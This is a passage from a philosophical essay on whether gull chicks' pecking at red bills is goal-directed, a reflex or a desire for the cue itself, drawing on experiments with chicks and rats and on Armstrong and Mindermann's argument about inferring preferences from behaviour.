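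Most of the errors a healthy chick could make also depend on what the cue is. Goethe's chicks also pecked at a bill with no red on it. They were mistaken if their state means "red thing", but not if it means "long thing with a point".

### Finding the cue

The gull chick's trigger is harder to state than the toad's, even for a single species. In June 1959 Hailman and his wife tested laughing gull chicks on an island off North Carolina. They showed each chick five flat cardboard models in random order, moving each one slightly in front of the chick for a minute and counting its pecks. Each of the three series included a plain profile of a laughing gull's head, which Hailman called the standard model.

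| What varied | Mean pecks per minute |
|---|---|
| Head (10 chicks) | Standard 19.2; misshapen head 14.2; bill with part of a head 7.4; bill alone 7.1; head alone 1.1 |
| Bill (9 chicks) | Pointed tip 26.9; standard 26.8; long and thin 20.7; rounded tip 10.1; very short 10.0 |
| Other details (9 chicks) | Detailed laughing gull 23.3; standard 15.2; herring gull 5.9; ring-billed gull 4.3; detailed laughing gull with white "food" in its bill 1.9 |

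Laughing gull chicks respond most to the bill, but the head also matters. The peck rates for a bill alone and a head alone add up to 8.2 a minute, less than half the rate for the two together. A description such as "red, thin, moving thing" therefore leaves out something these chicks respond to. It may still suit herring gulls and black-headed gulls, because in those species the head makes no difference to the number of pecks.

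Herring gull chicks peck at a long, thin bill more than at a normal one, but laughing gull chicks pecked at it slightly less, and the difference was too small to be statistically reliable. Hailman warned that comparisons between the species were tentative, since researchers had used different methods and chicks of different ages. His own chicks ranged from newly hatched to nearly ready to fly, so some had been looking at their parents for weeks. He also stopped testing chicks that ignored the first three models, so the averages describe chicks already inclined to peck.

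Hailman also recorded where the pecks landed. Chicks pecked the tip of a normal bill, but on the long, thin one they also pecked repeatedly at a point about halfway along. He suggested that they aim for a certain distance from the head. This makes more sense if pecking serves to find food, which the parent holds in its bill, than if a chick only wants to touch something red. But a defender of the cue reading can always include the distance in the cue and say that the chick wants to peck a red thing at a certain distance from a head.

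Delius and Thompson (1970), in *Brightness Dependence of Colour Preferences in Herring Gull Chicks*, tested colour preferences without a head or bill. They put chicks between one and three days old, nearly all herring gulls, in a small arena with two glass panels lit from behind, one red and one green. Each chick had five minutes to come within seven centimetres of a panel, and most chose clearly, squatting in front of one or leaning against it. In the first experiment, the researchers paired four strengths of red with four of green and ran each pairing four times. Each percentage below is based on 16 trials.

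| Strength of the light, relative to a starting level | Trials in which chicks chose red of this strength | Trials in which chicks chose green of this strength |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 81% | 31% |
| One quarter | 81% | 6% |
| One tenth | 75% | 31% |
| One twentieth | 69% | 25% |

Red attracted the chicks about equally at every brightness, but green's attraction depended heavily on its brightness and almost vanished at medium levels. A second experiment of 168 trials showed the same pattern, with chicks choosing red in 58 to 65 per cent of trials and green of medium brightness in only 8 per cent.

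The results for other colours weaken this evidence that redness itself is the cue. When Delius and Thompson paired red with white, chicks chose red only about half the time, and they chose the brightest white in 62 per cent of its trials. Thompson had earlier found that chicks liked blue as much as red, though no parent has a blue bill. The researchers called the function of the blue preference "mysterious" and said it might even endanger chicks that hatch on cliffs above the sea. The red preference puzzled them too, because a parent's spot is hard to see from a distance, and the arena test was more like walking towards a parent or looking for cover than like feeding.

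A gull's eye is most sensitive to green light, so they proposed that a filter somewhere between the eye and the behaviour turns the green signal down and the red and blue signals up. They also proposed that the response to red reaches its maximum even in dim light, which would explain why the strength of the red made so little difference. If so, the steadiness of the red preference could come simply from a limit on how strongly one kind of cell can drive the chick, and is not a sign of constancy in Burge's sense.

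Evolution seems more likely to have left the chick with a set of sensitivities, some of which do nothing for feeding, than with a goal of reaching blue things and bright white ones. We would have to credit the chick with that goal if we inferred its goals directly from these results.

### When the stick beats the bill

Herring gull chicks are drawn to the banded rod, which makes it even harder to say what they want. If their goal were to reach the natural cue, a red patch on a yellow bill, the parent's bill should be the best match and the rod a poor one.

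The natural cue therefore cannot be the goal. An open-ended goal fits better, such as "the thinner and the more sharply marked, the better". In a colony, this leads a chick to its parent's bill because nothing nearby satisfies it better. Selection would not have favoured an upper limit, since ancestral chicks did not encounter striped rods. Human tastes may work in a similar way. A child who prefers boiled sweets to ripe plums likes sweetness, and it would be strange to insist that the child really wants fruit.

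If the cue itself is a gull chick's goal, that goal is hard to distinguish from a list of whatever gets the most pecks. Researchers show the chick some objects, see which it pecks most, and describe its goal as reaching things like that. If a new object gets more pecks, they revise the description. Because they define the goal by the peck counts, the chick can never fail to get what it wants. Hailman found that the favourite shape differs between gull species, so the description could need a lot of revision.

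It is also uncertain whether the detector can represent a rod as more extreme than any bill. Neander's 2017 book suggests how it could. A detector may have the function of varying with some feature of the world, so that similar features produce similar states. A state that never occurred in the species' past can then get its meaning from its place on the scale. The rod might put the chick's detector into a state that means "thinner than any bill". Mendelovici and Bourget doubt that a scale can settle such meanings. They imagine a system with five states for different rates of acceleration, where two of the states never occurred while selection was shaping the system. The steps on the scale need not be even, so the system's history fits several different meanings for those two states. They lie between states whose meanings history has fixed. A rod more extreme than every natural bill would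 produce a state beyond that range, so history would constrain its meaning even less.

### Working for the cue

Counting a chick's pecks at a cue cannot show whether the chick wants it, because the pecking is what needs explaining. A better test is to make the animal perform some other action to get the cue, one it would not otherwise direct at the cue, with nothing else following. If the animal learns the action and keeps doing it, the cue is itself a reward, because a cue that only triggered a response would give the animal no reason to seek it out.

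Newly hatched birds of other species have passed this test. In 1969 Patrick Bateson and Ellen Reese reported that day-old birds learned to press a pedal that turned on a conspicuous light. The light brought no food, and the birds had had little time to associate lights with food, as rats do when they become attracted to a cue that repeatedly comes before meals.

Imprinting is the process by which many young birds become attached to a conspicuous object that they see soon after hatching, normally their mother. In one imprinting experiment, whose abstract the Behaviorist Book Club reprints, experimenters exposed newly hatched ducklings to an object, then trained them to peck a key by showing them the object as a reward. Pecking a key is very different from following a mother, so it is probably not just part of the response that the object would have triggered anyway.

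These experiments make it credible, but not certain, that a very young bird can want a sight for its own sake. A reward can strengthen an action even if the animal has no idea what the action will bring. A defender of the target reading can also say that the duckling wants its mother and works for the object only because it mistakes the object for her.

Neither Hailman's experiments nor Delius and Thompson's provide a comparable test for gull chicks. The arena comes closer because its chicks had to walk, but both panels were already lit and a chick's approach changed only its distance from them. A gull version of the pedal test would keep the banded rod out of sight until the chick pressed. A second chick would see the rod at the same moments whatever it did, to check that the rod was not just making chicks restless and more likely to tread on things. If only the first chick learned to press,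 seeing the rod would be rewarding to it.

It would also help to run the test on chicks that had just eaten. Hailman cites work by Uli Weidmann showing that black-headed gull chicks peck less soon after being fed. A chick that wanted red things for their own sake should want them just as much when full, so this is some evidence against that version of the cue reading. It is not decisive, because hunger might increase a chick's desire for red things as well as for food. If a full chick pressed the pedal for the rod, and kept pressing although this never brought food, that would be much better evidence that it wanted the cue.

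## No goal at all

On the reflex reading, red, thin, moving things set off the chick's peck, and the chick has no goal, whether a meal or contact with something red. This reading predicts that a chick could peck hard at the banded rod every time it appeared and yet never learn to press a pedal that brings the rod into view.

A peck can weaken with repetition or strengthen with hunger and still be a reflex, as long as neither an expectation of an outcome nor a desire for one helps cause it.

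Nobody can observe that a desire is missing, so the case for calling a response a reflex depends partly on who bears the burden of proof. The psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson place that burden on anyone who credits an animal with a goal.

### A belief about the outcome and a desire for it

Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, restate a standard they first proposed in 1990. Their standard lets us explain an animal's action by its beliefs and desires only if experiments show that the action depends on an *instrumental belief*, a belief that the action causes a certain outcome, and on a desire for that outcome. The belief and the desire must also combine rationally. For example, someone who flips a switch because she wants light and believes that the switch works the lamp will leave it alone if she learns that the bulb is dead or if she wants to sleep.

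By Heyes and Dickinson's standard, a gull chick pecks to be fed only if it wants food and pecks because it believes that pecking brings food. This is demanding for a bird a few hours old. Heyes and Dickinson defend the strictness by arguing that people explain almost anything by what it wants, including sunflowers that turn to the light and mimosas that react to touch. Unless researchers can say what would count against such an explanation, it means no more for a rat than for a sunflower.

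*Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes*, from Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science, quotes Dickinson's 2016 definition, which puts the same idea in terms of representations. On this definition, an action is goal-directed if it results from both a representation of the causal link between action and outcome and a representation of the outcome's current value to the animal.

Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, contrast goal-directed actions with habits. Past rewards establish a habit, which then occurs regardless of the reward's current value. Some machine-learning systems similarly store how much reward each response has brought in each situation, without predicting what the response will lead to. Unlike an innate reflex, a habit is learned, but no goal controls either response when it occurs.

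### Testing whether an action has a goal

Outcome devaluation tests whether an action depends on the current value of its outcome. A typical experiment with rats has four steps.

1. The experimenter trains a hungry rat to press a lever for food pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the rat eats some pellets and then receives an injection of lithium chloride, which makes it ill, so that it comes to dislike them. Alternatively, the rat eats pellets until it wants no more.
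3. The rat goes back to the lever, which now delivers nothing.
4. The experimenter compares its presses with those of rats for which the pellets have kept their value.

The lever must deliver nothing during the test. If pellets still came, the rat would taste them after pressing and could learn to stop, even if it had never known what the lever would bring. Without them, the rat can only use what it already knows, that the lever brings pellets and that the pellets are now disgusting. A rat that combines these two facts presses less, while a rat pressing out of habit carries on.

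People can fail this test too. Dolan and Dayan describe a study by Tricomi and colleagues in which people with a little training took account of a reward's lost value, but people with extensive training did not. Failure shows that the outcome's value isn't controlling the response now, but the subject may still have goals, and a goal may have played a part when the subject learned the response.

An experimenter can also overlook an animal's goal. Heyes and Dickinson report that making a rat thirsty instead of hungry changes how hard it works for sugar solution, but only if the rat has previously had the chance to drink the solution and eat food pellets while thirsty. An experimenter who skipped that step would see no change in effort and wrongly conclude that the rat was not working for the sugar, because one might expect thirst alone to change its desire for the solution.

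To test whether an animal knows that its action brings food, experimenters change the *contingency*, the extent to which food depends on the action. Once a rat has learned to press for pellets, they start delivering pellets just as often when it does not press. Pressing no longer affects how many pellets it gets, so a rat that pressed to get them will press less.

An *omission schedule* goes further, because the response now cancels the food. Heyes and Dickinson show one pigeon's record over 40 trials. A small visual signal had always come before food, and the pigeon had taken to pecking at it. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever the bird pecked. At first it pecked steadily and got nothing, so the signal stopped predicting food and the pecking died out. Food then followed the signal again, and the bird went back to pecking. It went through this cycle twice, and they say that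 such cycles often continue indefinitely. If the pigeon had pecked because it thought that pecking brought food, the meals it got by not pecking should have taught it to keep holding back, but they revived the pecking instead.

Woodruff and Starr (1978), in *Autoshaping of initial feeding and drinking reactions in newly hatched chicks*, force-fed chicks so that the birds had never approached or touched food or water themselves. They then lit a key before giving each chick food, water or sand, on an omission schedule, in which responding to the key cancelled the delivery. The chicks approached the key and made feeding or drinking movements at it when it signalled food or water, but not when it signalled sand. Food had never rewarded a peck, so reward cannot explain why they pecked. Their response depended on what the light signalled, so it was not just a fixed reaction to light. But the chicks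 could have responded this way without expecting it to get them anything.

### The food cup that ran away

A hungry animal that walks towards food seems clearly to be pursuing a goal. In *An approach through the looking-glass*, the psychologist Hershberger (1986) built a runway in which food moved further away when a chick walked towards it. He trained 40 domestic cockerel chicks, starting when they were four days old, to eat from a food cup in the apparatus. A device tracked each chick and moved the cup in the same direction.

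For 20 chicks, the food cup moved in the same direction as the chick and twice as far, so they could reach the food only by walking away from it. If a chick stood 50 centimetres from the cup and walked 10 centimetres towards it, the cup retreated 20 and the gap grew to 60. If the chick walked 10 centimetres away, the cup followed it for 20 and the gap shrank to 40. For the other 20 chicks, the cup moved half as far as they did, so they could reach it by walking towards it for longer than usual. Within each group, half the chicks saw only the cup move, and for the rest everything they could see moved with it.

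Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, and up to a minute on each trial to reach the cup.

| | Trials on which chicks reached the cup: only the cup moved | Trials on which chicks reached the cup: all the surroundings moved |
|---|---|---|
| Cup moved twice as far as the chick | 35% | 22% |
| Cup moved half as far as the chick | 99% | 94% |

When Hershberger switched off the tracking device at the end, all the groups reached the cup on at least 96 per cent of trials, which shows that the chicks could walk and wanted to eat. The other chicks had coped with a moving cup, so the difficulty came from the reversed direction. Some chicks ran after the cup so fast that they slipped and fell.

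Where only the cup moved, most chicks found a way to reach it for a time. A piece of glitter tape on the fixed wall marked the spot where chick and cup would meet, and the chicks learned to walk to the tape, turn and eat. As they got better at this, they began to turn towards the cup too soon, which drove it away. By the ninth day they were doing worse than the chicks whose whole surroundings moved.

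Chick No. 3, one of the chicks whose whole surroundings moved, reached the cup in 54 of its last 60 trials. It sidestepped along the runway with its head up, apparently ignoring the cup, until it was opposite the tape, and then lowered its head. If it lowered its head in the wrong place and saw the cup, it chased the cup away as the other chicks did, but soon gave up and went back to sidestepping. Even a chick that had learned movements that worked could not use them while looking at the food.

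By the belief and desire standard, the chicks were not acting on knowledge that approaching would get them to the cup, because a hundred trials in which walking forwards took the food away should have corrected that belief. Hershberger still thought the chicks had a goal. He concluded that a chick selects something to get closer to, so that it looms larger in its view, and that its legs then automatically do whatever normally brings this about. On his account, the chick intends a change in what it sees but does not choose the steps that would achieve it. Similarly, a thermostat with its wires crossed would heat a hot room even though it still has a set temperature.

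The runway is therefore good evidence that approach can be automatic, but weaker evidence that nothing guides it. A gull chick's peck could likewise be an automatic way of getting something the chick is seeking. Hershberger's runway also reversed the effects of walking, a condition that none of his chicks' ancestors had met. A painted stick changes much less, since it behaves like a bill in every way except that it brings no food.

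### Allen and Bekoff's objections

The philosopher Colin Allen and the ethologist Marc Bekoff criticised the 1990 argument, and Heyes and Dickinson replied in a 1995 paper. By their account, one criticism was that no experiment tests a hypothesis in isolation. If an animal fails to adjust, a researcher can always blame some other assumption, such as the assumption that the treatment changed what the animal wanted. Heyes and Dickinson accept this and give the thirsty rats as an example. They offer their criteria as useful in practice, not as logical proof. But they think the greater danger is attributing beliefs and desires too easily, because people are so ready to see purposes that such explanations tend to survive whatever the experiments show.

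Allen and Bekoff also argued that the tests neglect an animal's evolutionary history and natural surroundings. Heyes and Dickinson reply that natural selection fits behaviour to those surroundings, so even an unthinking response looks sensible there. A response with a goal should look different from one without only when the usual links between action and outcome break. This is why they care about a pigeon on an omission schedule and a chick in a backward runway, and why a gull chick pecking at its parent in the nest doesn't help decide between the readings.

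Allen and Bekoff had a more specific reply about Hershberger's chicks. The chicks reached the cup on roughly 30 per cent of trials, which might have been enough to preserve their belief that approaching brings food. Heyes and Dickinson answer by pointing to the pigeon's cycles of pecking and stopping. A bird that had merely failed to notice the new rule would have kept pecking at a steady rate, but the pigeon stopped, got food, and then started pecking again because it had got food.

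This answer is convincing for the pigeon but fits the chicks less well, because Hershberger attributed their decline to the rival attractions of the cup and the tape. A more direct answer comes from five of the chicks whose whole surroundings moved. They never got beyond the nearest starting position and averaged 0.9 successful trials out of ten a day, yet the more active of them still chased the cup to the far end of the runway. A belief that persists through so much failure is hard to distinguish from no belief, although these chicks also had training trials in which they started right next to the food.

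Allen and Bekoff's remaining objection is that a mental state may cause behaviour that isn't a means to anything. A person who believes she has made a fool of herself may blush, though blushing serves none of her desires. Likewise, an animal's response could fail every test of goal-directedness and still be a sign of something the animal believes. Heyes and Dickinson don't deny this, but they ask how anyone could tell such a response from one with no belief behind it, and they refuse to count such responses as evidence until someone answers.

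Okasha, a philosopher of biology, argues in *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022) that it is too strict to require a goal-directed animal to have learned which action produces which reward. An animal needs to learn this to reason "if I did this, I would get that", but it could act on something like a belief and a desire without such reasoning. Okasha prefers to call behaviour goal-directed when it is so flexible and complex that no other explanation is adequate, though he admits that this is vaguer. A hatchling's peck would probably fail his test as well, since the trigger and the movement are so simple.

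### Rats that go to the signal

Laboratory rats show a learned version of the chick's attraction to a cue. An experimenter pushes a lever into the cage for a few seconds, withdraws it, and delivers food to a cup some distance away, whatever the rat does. Some rats wait at the cup, while others go to the lever and handle it. Psychologists call these responses *goal-tracking* and *sign-tracking*. If sign-trackers go to the lever because they expect food, making the food unappealing should make them approach the lever less.

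Morrison, Bamkole and Nicola (2015), in *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation*, trained 48 rats in this way, with a lever that stayed out for eight seconds and a drop of sugar water as the reward. They scored each rat on a scale from −1 (only visited the cup) to +1 (only touched the lever). They then devalued the sugar for half the rats by letting them drink it in their home cages and immediately giving them lithium chloride to make them ill. The other half received the sugar and the lithium chloride on different days.

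The treatment worked, and many of the rats that had fallen ill after the sugar later drank none. But when the lever reappeared without sugar following it, these rats touched it more than before. They visited the cup less, although the drop across the whole group was not statistically reliable. The other rats did not change significantly on either measure.

The shift came almost entirely from the goal-trackers, and the more a rat had favoured the cup, the more its visits fell. The sign-trackers kept going to both places. Morrison and colleagues suggest that the cup had become a cue for these rats, so a rat at the cup might not be there for the food. They classed the upper half of the scores as sign-trackers, with a dividing line at −0.466, so many of these rats visited the cup more than they touched the lever. The experiment is therefore better evidence about two ways of responding than about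 two kinds of rat.

Nasser, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Individual variability in behavioral flexibility predicts sign-tracking tendency*, did the experiment in the opposite order. They trained rats to expect food after a light, devalued the food, measured how much the rats still responded to the light, and then tested them with a lever. The rats that had kept responding to the light tended to become sign-trackers. Insensitivity to an outcome's value thus seems to depend partly on the animal, not just on the lever.

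Whether animals respond less when the food loses its value also depends on training and on how the value is lost. In *Effects of Limited and Extended Pavlovian Training on Devaluation Sensitivity* (Keefer, Bacharach and colleagues, 2020), 48 rats had an hour to eat before each test. They ate the pellets that followed the lever on one test day and their ordinary chow on the other. The rats were full both times, so any difference between the tests came from the value of the pellets. After five training sessions, the 15 goal-trackers responded less when they were full of pellets, but the 19 sign-trackers did not. After 17 sessions, the sign-trackers also touched the lever less when full of pellets.

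Keefer and colleagues then trained 38 new rats for 17 sessions and devalued the pellets with illness instead. This time the other rats responded less, but the sign-trackers did not. The results may differ because a rat full of pellets needs little or no inference to treat them as worthless, whereas a rat that fell ill in its home cage has to apply that experience to a lever in a different place. Other laboratories disagree about whether sign-tracking survives devaluation, even by illness. Morrison and colleagues mention an early experiment by Cleland and Davey in which two levers and two rewards repeatedly swapped places and rats pressed less for a reward that had lost its value.

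Many of Keefer's goal-trackers shifted to the lever during training. They remained sensitive to the value of the pellets, though the effect was borderline when only lever contacts were counted. Two rats can therefore approach a lever in the same way, one because of the food it expects and the other regardless of the food.

### Reflex or fondness for the lever

A sign-tracking rat that still goes to the lever when sugar disgusts it is not going there for the sugar. The lever may now trigger the approach (the reflex reading), or the rat may have come to want the lever itself (the cue reading). Both readings predict that the rat will keep going to the lever, because making the sugar disgusting neither removes the trigger nor makes the lever less attractive.

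There is separate evidence that sign-trackers want the lever. Morrison and colleagues cite work by Robinson and Flagel in which sign-trackers, but not goal-trackers, worked to make the lever appear when no food followed. The pedal experiments provided the same kind of evidence for newly hatched birds. The result supports the cue reading of sign-tracking only because the rats did something other than approach the lever. Devaluation alone would not have settled whether they wanted it.

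The result therefore doesn't transfer directly to gulls. The lever came to attract the rat by preceding food, while red things attract a gull chick before it has eaten anything. If a red bill lost its food value, the chick would have even less reason than the rat to lose the attraction, because it hatched with it. If the attraction persisted, that would be evidence against a desire for food, but it wouldn't favour either a reflex or a desire for red things.

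### Testing a gull chick

Weidmann saw gull chicks peck less after a meal, but this fits all three readings. A full chick might want food less, enjoy red things less or have a reflex that is harder to trigger. Hunger changes an animal's general state as well as the value of a meal, so Keefer and colleagues compared rats with two kinds of fullness instead of comparing full rats with hungry ones.

In a similar test for gulls, chicks a few days old would get fish from one model head and worms from another, with different markings on the two bills. An experimenter would let them eat their fill of fish and then show them both heads without food. If they pecked less at the fish head than at the worm head, they would be taking account of what each bill usually provides, because a general loss of appetite could not explain the difference. A second group would fill up on worms instead, in case the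 chicks found one head more attractive.

Even a clear result would not show that the chicks understood that pecking makes fish appear. They might expect fish when they saw one head and lose interest in it, as goal-tracking rats lose interest in the cup. To test whether they understood, the experimenter would have to change whether food depended on pecking. A model head would first give food only when the chick pecked, then equally often whether or not it pecked. A chick that pecked to obtain food would then peck the head less, though it would still have to peck at the food to eat.

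Miller and Conover's work on ring-billed gulls included part of this test by accident. Parents offered food whether or not a chick could peck at the bill, and the silenced chicks kept pecking although parents hardly ever fed them. Both findings fit the reflex reading, but neither is a proper test of it, because the chicks had not first learned that pecking worked and may have pecked to find or seize food.

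An omission schedule would be a stricter test, because a chick would get food only if it kept its beak away from the bill for, say, ten seconds. A hungry chick that learned to hold back would meet the belief and desire standard better than one that had only learned to peck. If a chick's pecking instead died out and returned each time food did, like the pigeon's, it would look like a response triggered by the sight of a bill.

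These experiments suit a chick with some experience of food better than a hatchling. An incubator-hatched chick has not yet learned anything about food that an experimenter could devalue, and it has never eaten when full. The rats that had never drunk sugar water while thirsty failed to adjust to thirst, although the rest of the experiment shows that they could. A hatchling might also fail because it lacks experience. Under Heyes and Dickinson's standard, a hatchling's first peck counts as having no goal unless someone proves otherwise, and the available tests could hardly provide that proof.

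### Whether the detector represents anything

Even if the first peck is a reflex, the state that triggers it might represent something, as a smoke alarm's signal arguably does. Tyler Burge thinks that the states behind such simple responses do not represent anything. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), he argues that we can explain the response by what the animal's senses can tell apart and by the biological function of that sensitivity, and that calling the state accurate or inaccurate "yields no empirical illumination".

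Artiga (2016), in *Liberal Representationalism*, sets out the reasoning as an argument from exclusion. A state is a representation only if calling it one helps to explain something. Causes and functions can fully explain a simple detector, which leaves nothing for representation to explain, so the detector does not represent. Michael Rescorla applies the same argument to the magnetic bacteria that swim to their deaths, since a biochemical account explains everything they do.

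Artiga replies that one complete explanation excludes another only if the two are independent. Explaining why ice floats by the structure of H₂O doesn't show that water is irrelevant, because water is H₂O. According to teleosemantic theories, being a representation is just having a certain role in a system of detectors and responses with selected functions. If these theories are right, the functional explanation already describes a representation. Burge's argument works only if they are wrong, so it can't be used to refute them.

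The reply succeeds as a defence of teleosemantics, but it doesn't give a reason to believe the theory or show what anyone gains by calling the chick's state a representation. Artiga accepts that the word may be of little use in simple cases, and argues that a theory requires it to be useful only in the central ones.

He also considers Kim Sterelny's different attempt to separate detectors from true representations. Many ants carry dead nestmates out of the nest when they detect certain chemicals. When researchers put extracts from dead ants on live pupae, workers took 90 per cent of them to the refuse pile. Piping plovers, in contrast, use many signs to recognise a predator and draw it away from their young. Sterelny argues that the plover represents danger, because danger would have prompted this behaviour even if the signs had been different. The ants always respond to the same chemical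 cue, so Sterelny credits them with no representation.

A hatchling that pecks at a red stick resembles the ants, while an older chick that knows its parents by voice and appearance is closer to the plover. But Artiga answers that the contrast could equally be a difference in what the animals represent, with the ant perhaps representing the chemical and the plover the predator. On this view, a hatchling's detector would represent the red patch, as Neander claims, and its peck could still be a reflex.

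### Goals in the eye of the observer

Hershberger describes his chicks walking away from the cup with "an air of nonchalance", pecking at the wall with pretended interest, and then wheeling round to lunge at the food. This description is hard to reconcile with his own explanation, in which the chick's legs move automatically. Okasha discusses why people describe animals like this. Experiments suggest that from an early age humans tend to see intention and purpose where there is none. Okasha suggests that the processes biologists call goal-directed, from the growth of a tadpole to a firefly's display, may have nothing in common except that they seem to us like the deliberate pursuit of an end. If so, we project the goal onto the animal.

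*Portia* spiders detour around obstacles when hunting, even when this takes the prey out of sight, and they seem to study the route before setting off. Experiments have shown that they follow a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of view, which happens to lead them along the right path. Explaining the detour by a plan would miss how the spider does it. Gull watchers may have made a similar mistake by calling the chick's pecks "food-begging", as Miller and Conover warned.

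Projection explains why the target reading comes so easily, but it does not show that an animal has no goal. Okasha does not think that every animal goal is a projection. If inner representations cause much of what humans do, he sees every reason to allow that they cause some of what other animals do, given shared ancestry and similar nervous systems. But he doubts that behaviour alone can settle which goal an animal has. Plankton that move up and down in the water each day respond mainly to light, and an observer could say that their goal is to keep the light constant. Yet the habit probably evolved for a benefit that varies with light, such as safety from predators.

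Okasha thinks that if goals are real, they are most likely inner states that represent an end and help to bring it about. For example, an animal might compare how things are with how they should be and act to remove the difference. Hershberger's chicks fit this description by his account, in which they compared the sight of the cup with the sight they were trying to get and moved accordingly. They fail Heyes and Dickinson's standard, however, because they never learned what their movements did. A gull chick that corrected its aim as a bill swung past might also have a goal in Okasha's sense, that of bringing its beak into contact with the patch, without any belief about pecking or desire for food.

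## Telling a mistaken detector from a different goal

A chick that corrects its aim as a bill swings past may be after the red patch or the meal that usually comes with it, and its pecks would look the same either way. Suppose a hatchling pecks 30 times a minute at a banded red rod, 25 times at its parent's bill and hardly ever at a white stick. The chick could be seeking food and mistaking the rod for a bill, seeking the red patch itself, or pecking by reflex, and each explanation fits all of these pecks.

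| Description | What the chick wants | What it takes the rod to be | Why it pecks the rod more than the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food goal, false belief | Food | A source of food, wrongly | The rod looks even more like a source of food |
| Cue goal, true belief | A red, thin, moving thing to peck | A red, thin, moving thing, rightly | The rod is closer to what it wants |
| Bare rule | Nothing | Nothing that the explanation needs | The rod sets off the rule more strongly |

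Beliefs and desires trade off like this for any animal. Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, observes that we can infer what an animal wants from its behaviour only if we know what it thinks, and vice versa. A theorist can therefore attribute the same behaviour to a different desire by changing the belief to match. Bennett's deliberately silly example is an animal that screams at an eagle because it wants to eat the eagle and thinks the scream will make the bird fall dead. To rule out such explanations, he ties an animal's beliefs to what it can sense and assumes that its desires stay much the same unless its condition changes, as it does after a large meal.

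Neither check rules out any of the three descriptions of the chick. The chick's eyes detect the rod's redness and thinness whether it takes these as signs of food or simply likes them. Weidmann found that chicks peck less after a meal, which also fits all three descriptions.

### Every goal fits every behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this problem. They were thinking of machines that try to work out what people want by watching them, but the proof covers anything that acts. It has three parts:

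- The *reward function*, R, gives each action in each situation a number for how much the creature wants it.
- The *planner*, p, is whatever turns those wants into behaviour, including every bias and mistake.
- The *policy*, π, is the resulting behaviour, a list of what the creature does in each situation. So p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows a creature's whole policy, including what it would do in situations no experimenter has tried. Even so, the policy doesn't narrow down what the creature wants. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the same policy. A chick that wants above all to be eaten by a fox could therefore peck exactly as real chicks do, if its planner were bad enough.

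Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out contrived ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward function together by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs them. They show that, for any policy, three contrived pairs are among the simplest that fit it. For the imaginary chick, the pairs look like this.

| Planner | What the chick wants | What the planner does |
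|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Nothing: every action scores 0 | Produces the chick's usual behaviour whatever the scores |
| Greedy | 1 point for pecking the rod or the bill and for ignoring the white stick, 0 for anything else | Picks the action with the highest score |
| Anti-greedy | −1 point for each of those same actions, 0 for anything else | Picks the action with the lowest score |

No pair that produces the policy can be much simpler than these contrived ones. Applying a pair's planner to its reward gives the policy, so the pair cannot be much simpler than the policy itself, and each contrived pair consists of only the policy and a few fixed instructions.

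The indifferent planner is the reflex reading. The greedy planner is the most extreme cue reading, in which the chick's goal is just a list of whatever it does. A preference for simplicity does not rule out the anti-greedy chick, which hates pecking red things and always does the opposite of what it wants, though nobody defends that reading. In general, reversing both the goal and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds only a couple of minus signs to the program, so a sensible account of a creature and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

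The proof holds only for programming languages that can express those few instructions briefly, as ordinary ones can, because the length of a program depends on the language. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without a proof, that the true account of a human being is more complex than the contrived ones, because it has to include the exact strength of each bias. A gull chick has far fewer habits to explain. "It wants food and takes red, thin things for a source of it" may need hardly more words than "it pecks at red, thin things", so simplicity may do little to favour any of the three readings.

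People nevertheless often agree about what others want and where they slip up. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about goals and rationality that don't come from observation. Outcome devaluation relies on one such assumption, that making a rat ill after it drinks sugar water changes what the rat wants and not how it pursues it. The assumption is reasonable, but it doesn't come from the rat's behaviour, and someone who rejected it could attribute any result to a change in the planner. This is a mathematical counterpart of Allen and Bekoff's complaint that no experiment tests a hypothesis in isolation.

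If a bias made sense in the environment of a creature's ancestors, an observer might try to supply the missing assumption by treating the bias as rational there and inferring the goal from that. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this requires human goals to be roughly the same as evolution's, which they think is certainly false. For the gull, it would mean assuming that the chick wants whatever pecking brought its ancestors, which presupposes the target reading instead of supporting it.

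### A state that describes and directs

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that behaviour comes from a goal and something separate that acts on it. A hatchling may not have these two parts. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, starts from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's point about grocery lists. When the list and the bag don't match, the mistake is in the bag if the list was of things to buy, but in the list if it was a record of what someone bought. A list of things to buy is *directive*, and a record is *descriptive*. Millikan proposes that some representations are both at once, and names them after the two-headed pushmi-pullyu in the Doctor Dolittle stories.

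Millikan's example is the call a hen makes when she finds food. It both describes the situation, roughly as "here's food now", and directs the chicks to come and eat. Millikan thinks the call makes the chicks run directly, without first forming a belief about where the food is, consulting their desire to eat, and drawing a conclusion. Separate beliefs and desires are useless until an animal can combine them by inference, so she expects states that both describe and direct to have evolved earlier.

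The state that sets off a gull chick's peck could be wired to that one response, with a content such as "food here, peck it". If the chick has no separate desire, the target reading (it wants food) and the cue reading (it wants red things) no longer differ over what it wants. An animal that wants food can combine that desire with new information, so it might learn to follow a voice, press a pedal or leave alone a stick that yields no food. Likewise, an animal that wants red things might learn to press a pedal that brings one into view. A state wired to a single response cannot combine with anything, so the chick would behave as the reflex reading predicts, whatever the content of its state.

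The readings could still differ over that content. The descriptive half might be "parent with food here", which is false of a stick, or "red, thin thing here", which is true of it. Millikan (2002), in *A theory of representation to complement TEC*, holds that even the most primitive representations are mostly about things out in the world, but this fits both contents, since a red patch is out in the world as much as a parent is. For her, the choice between them depends on her usual test of what had to be present for the response to succeed, and that test favours food or the parent.

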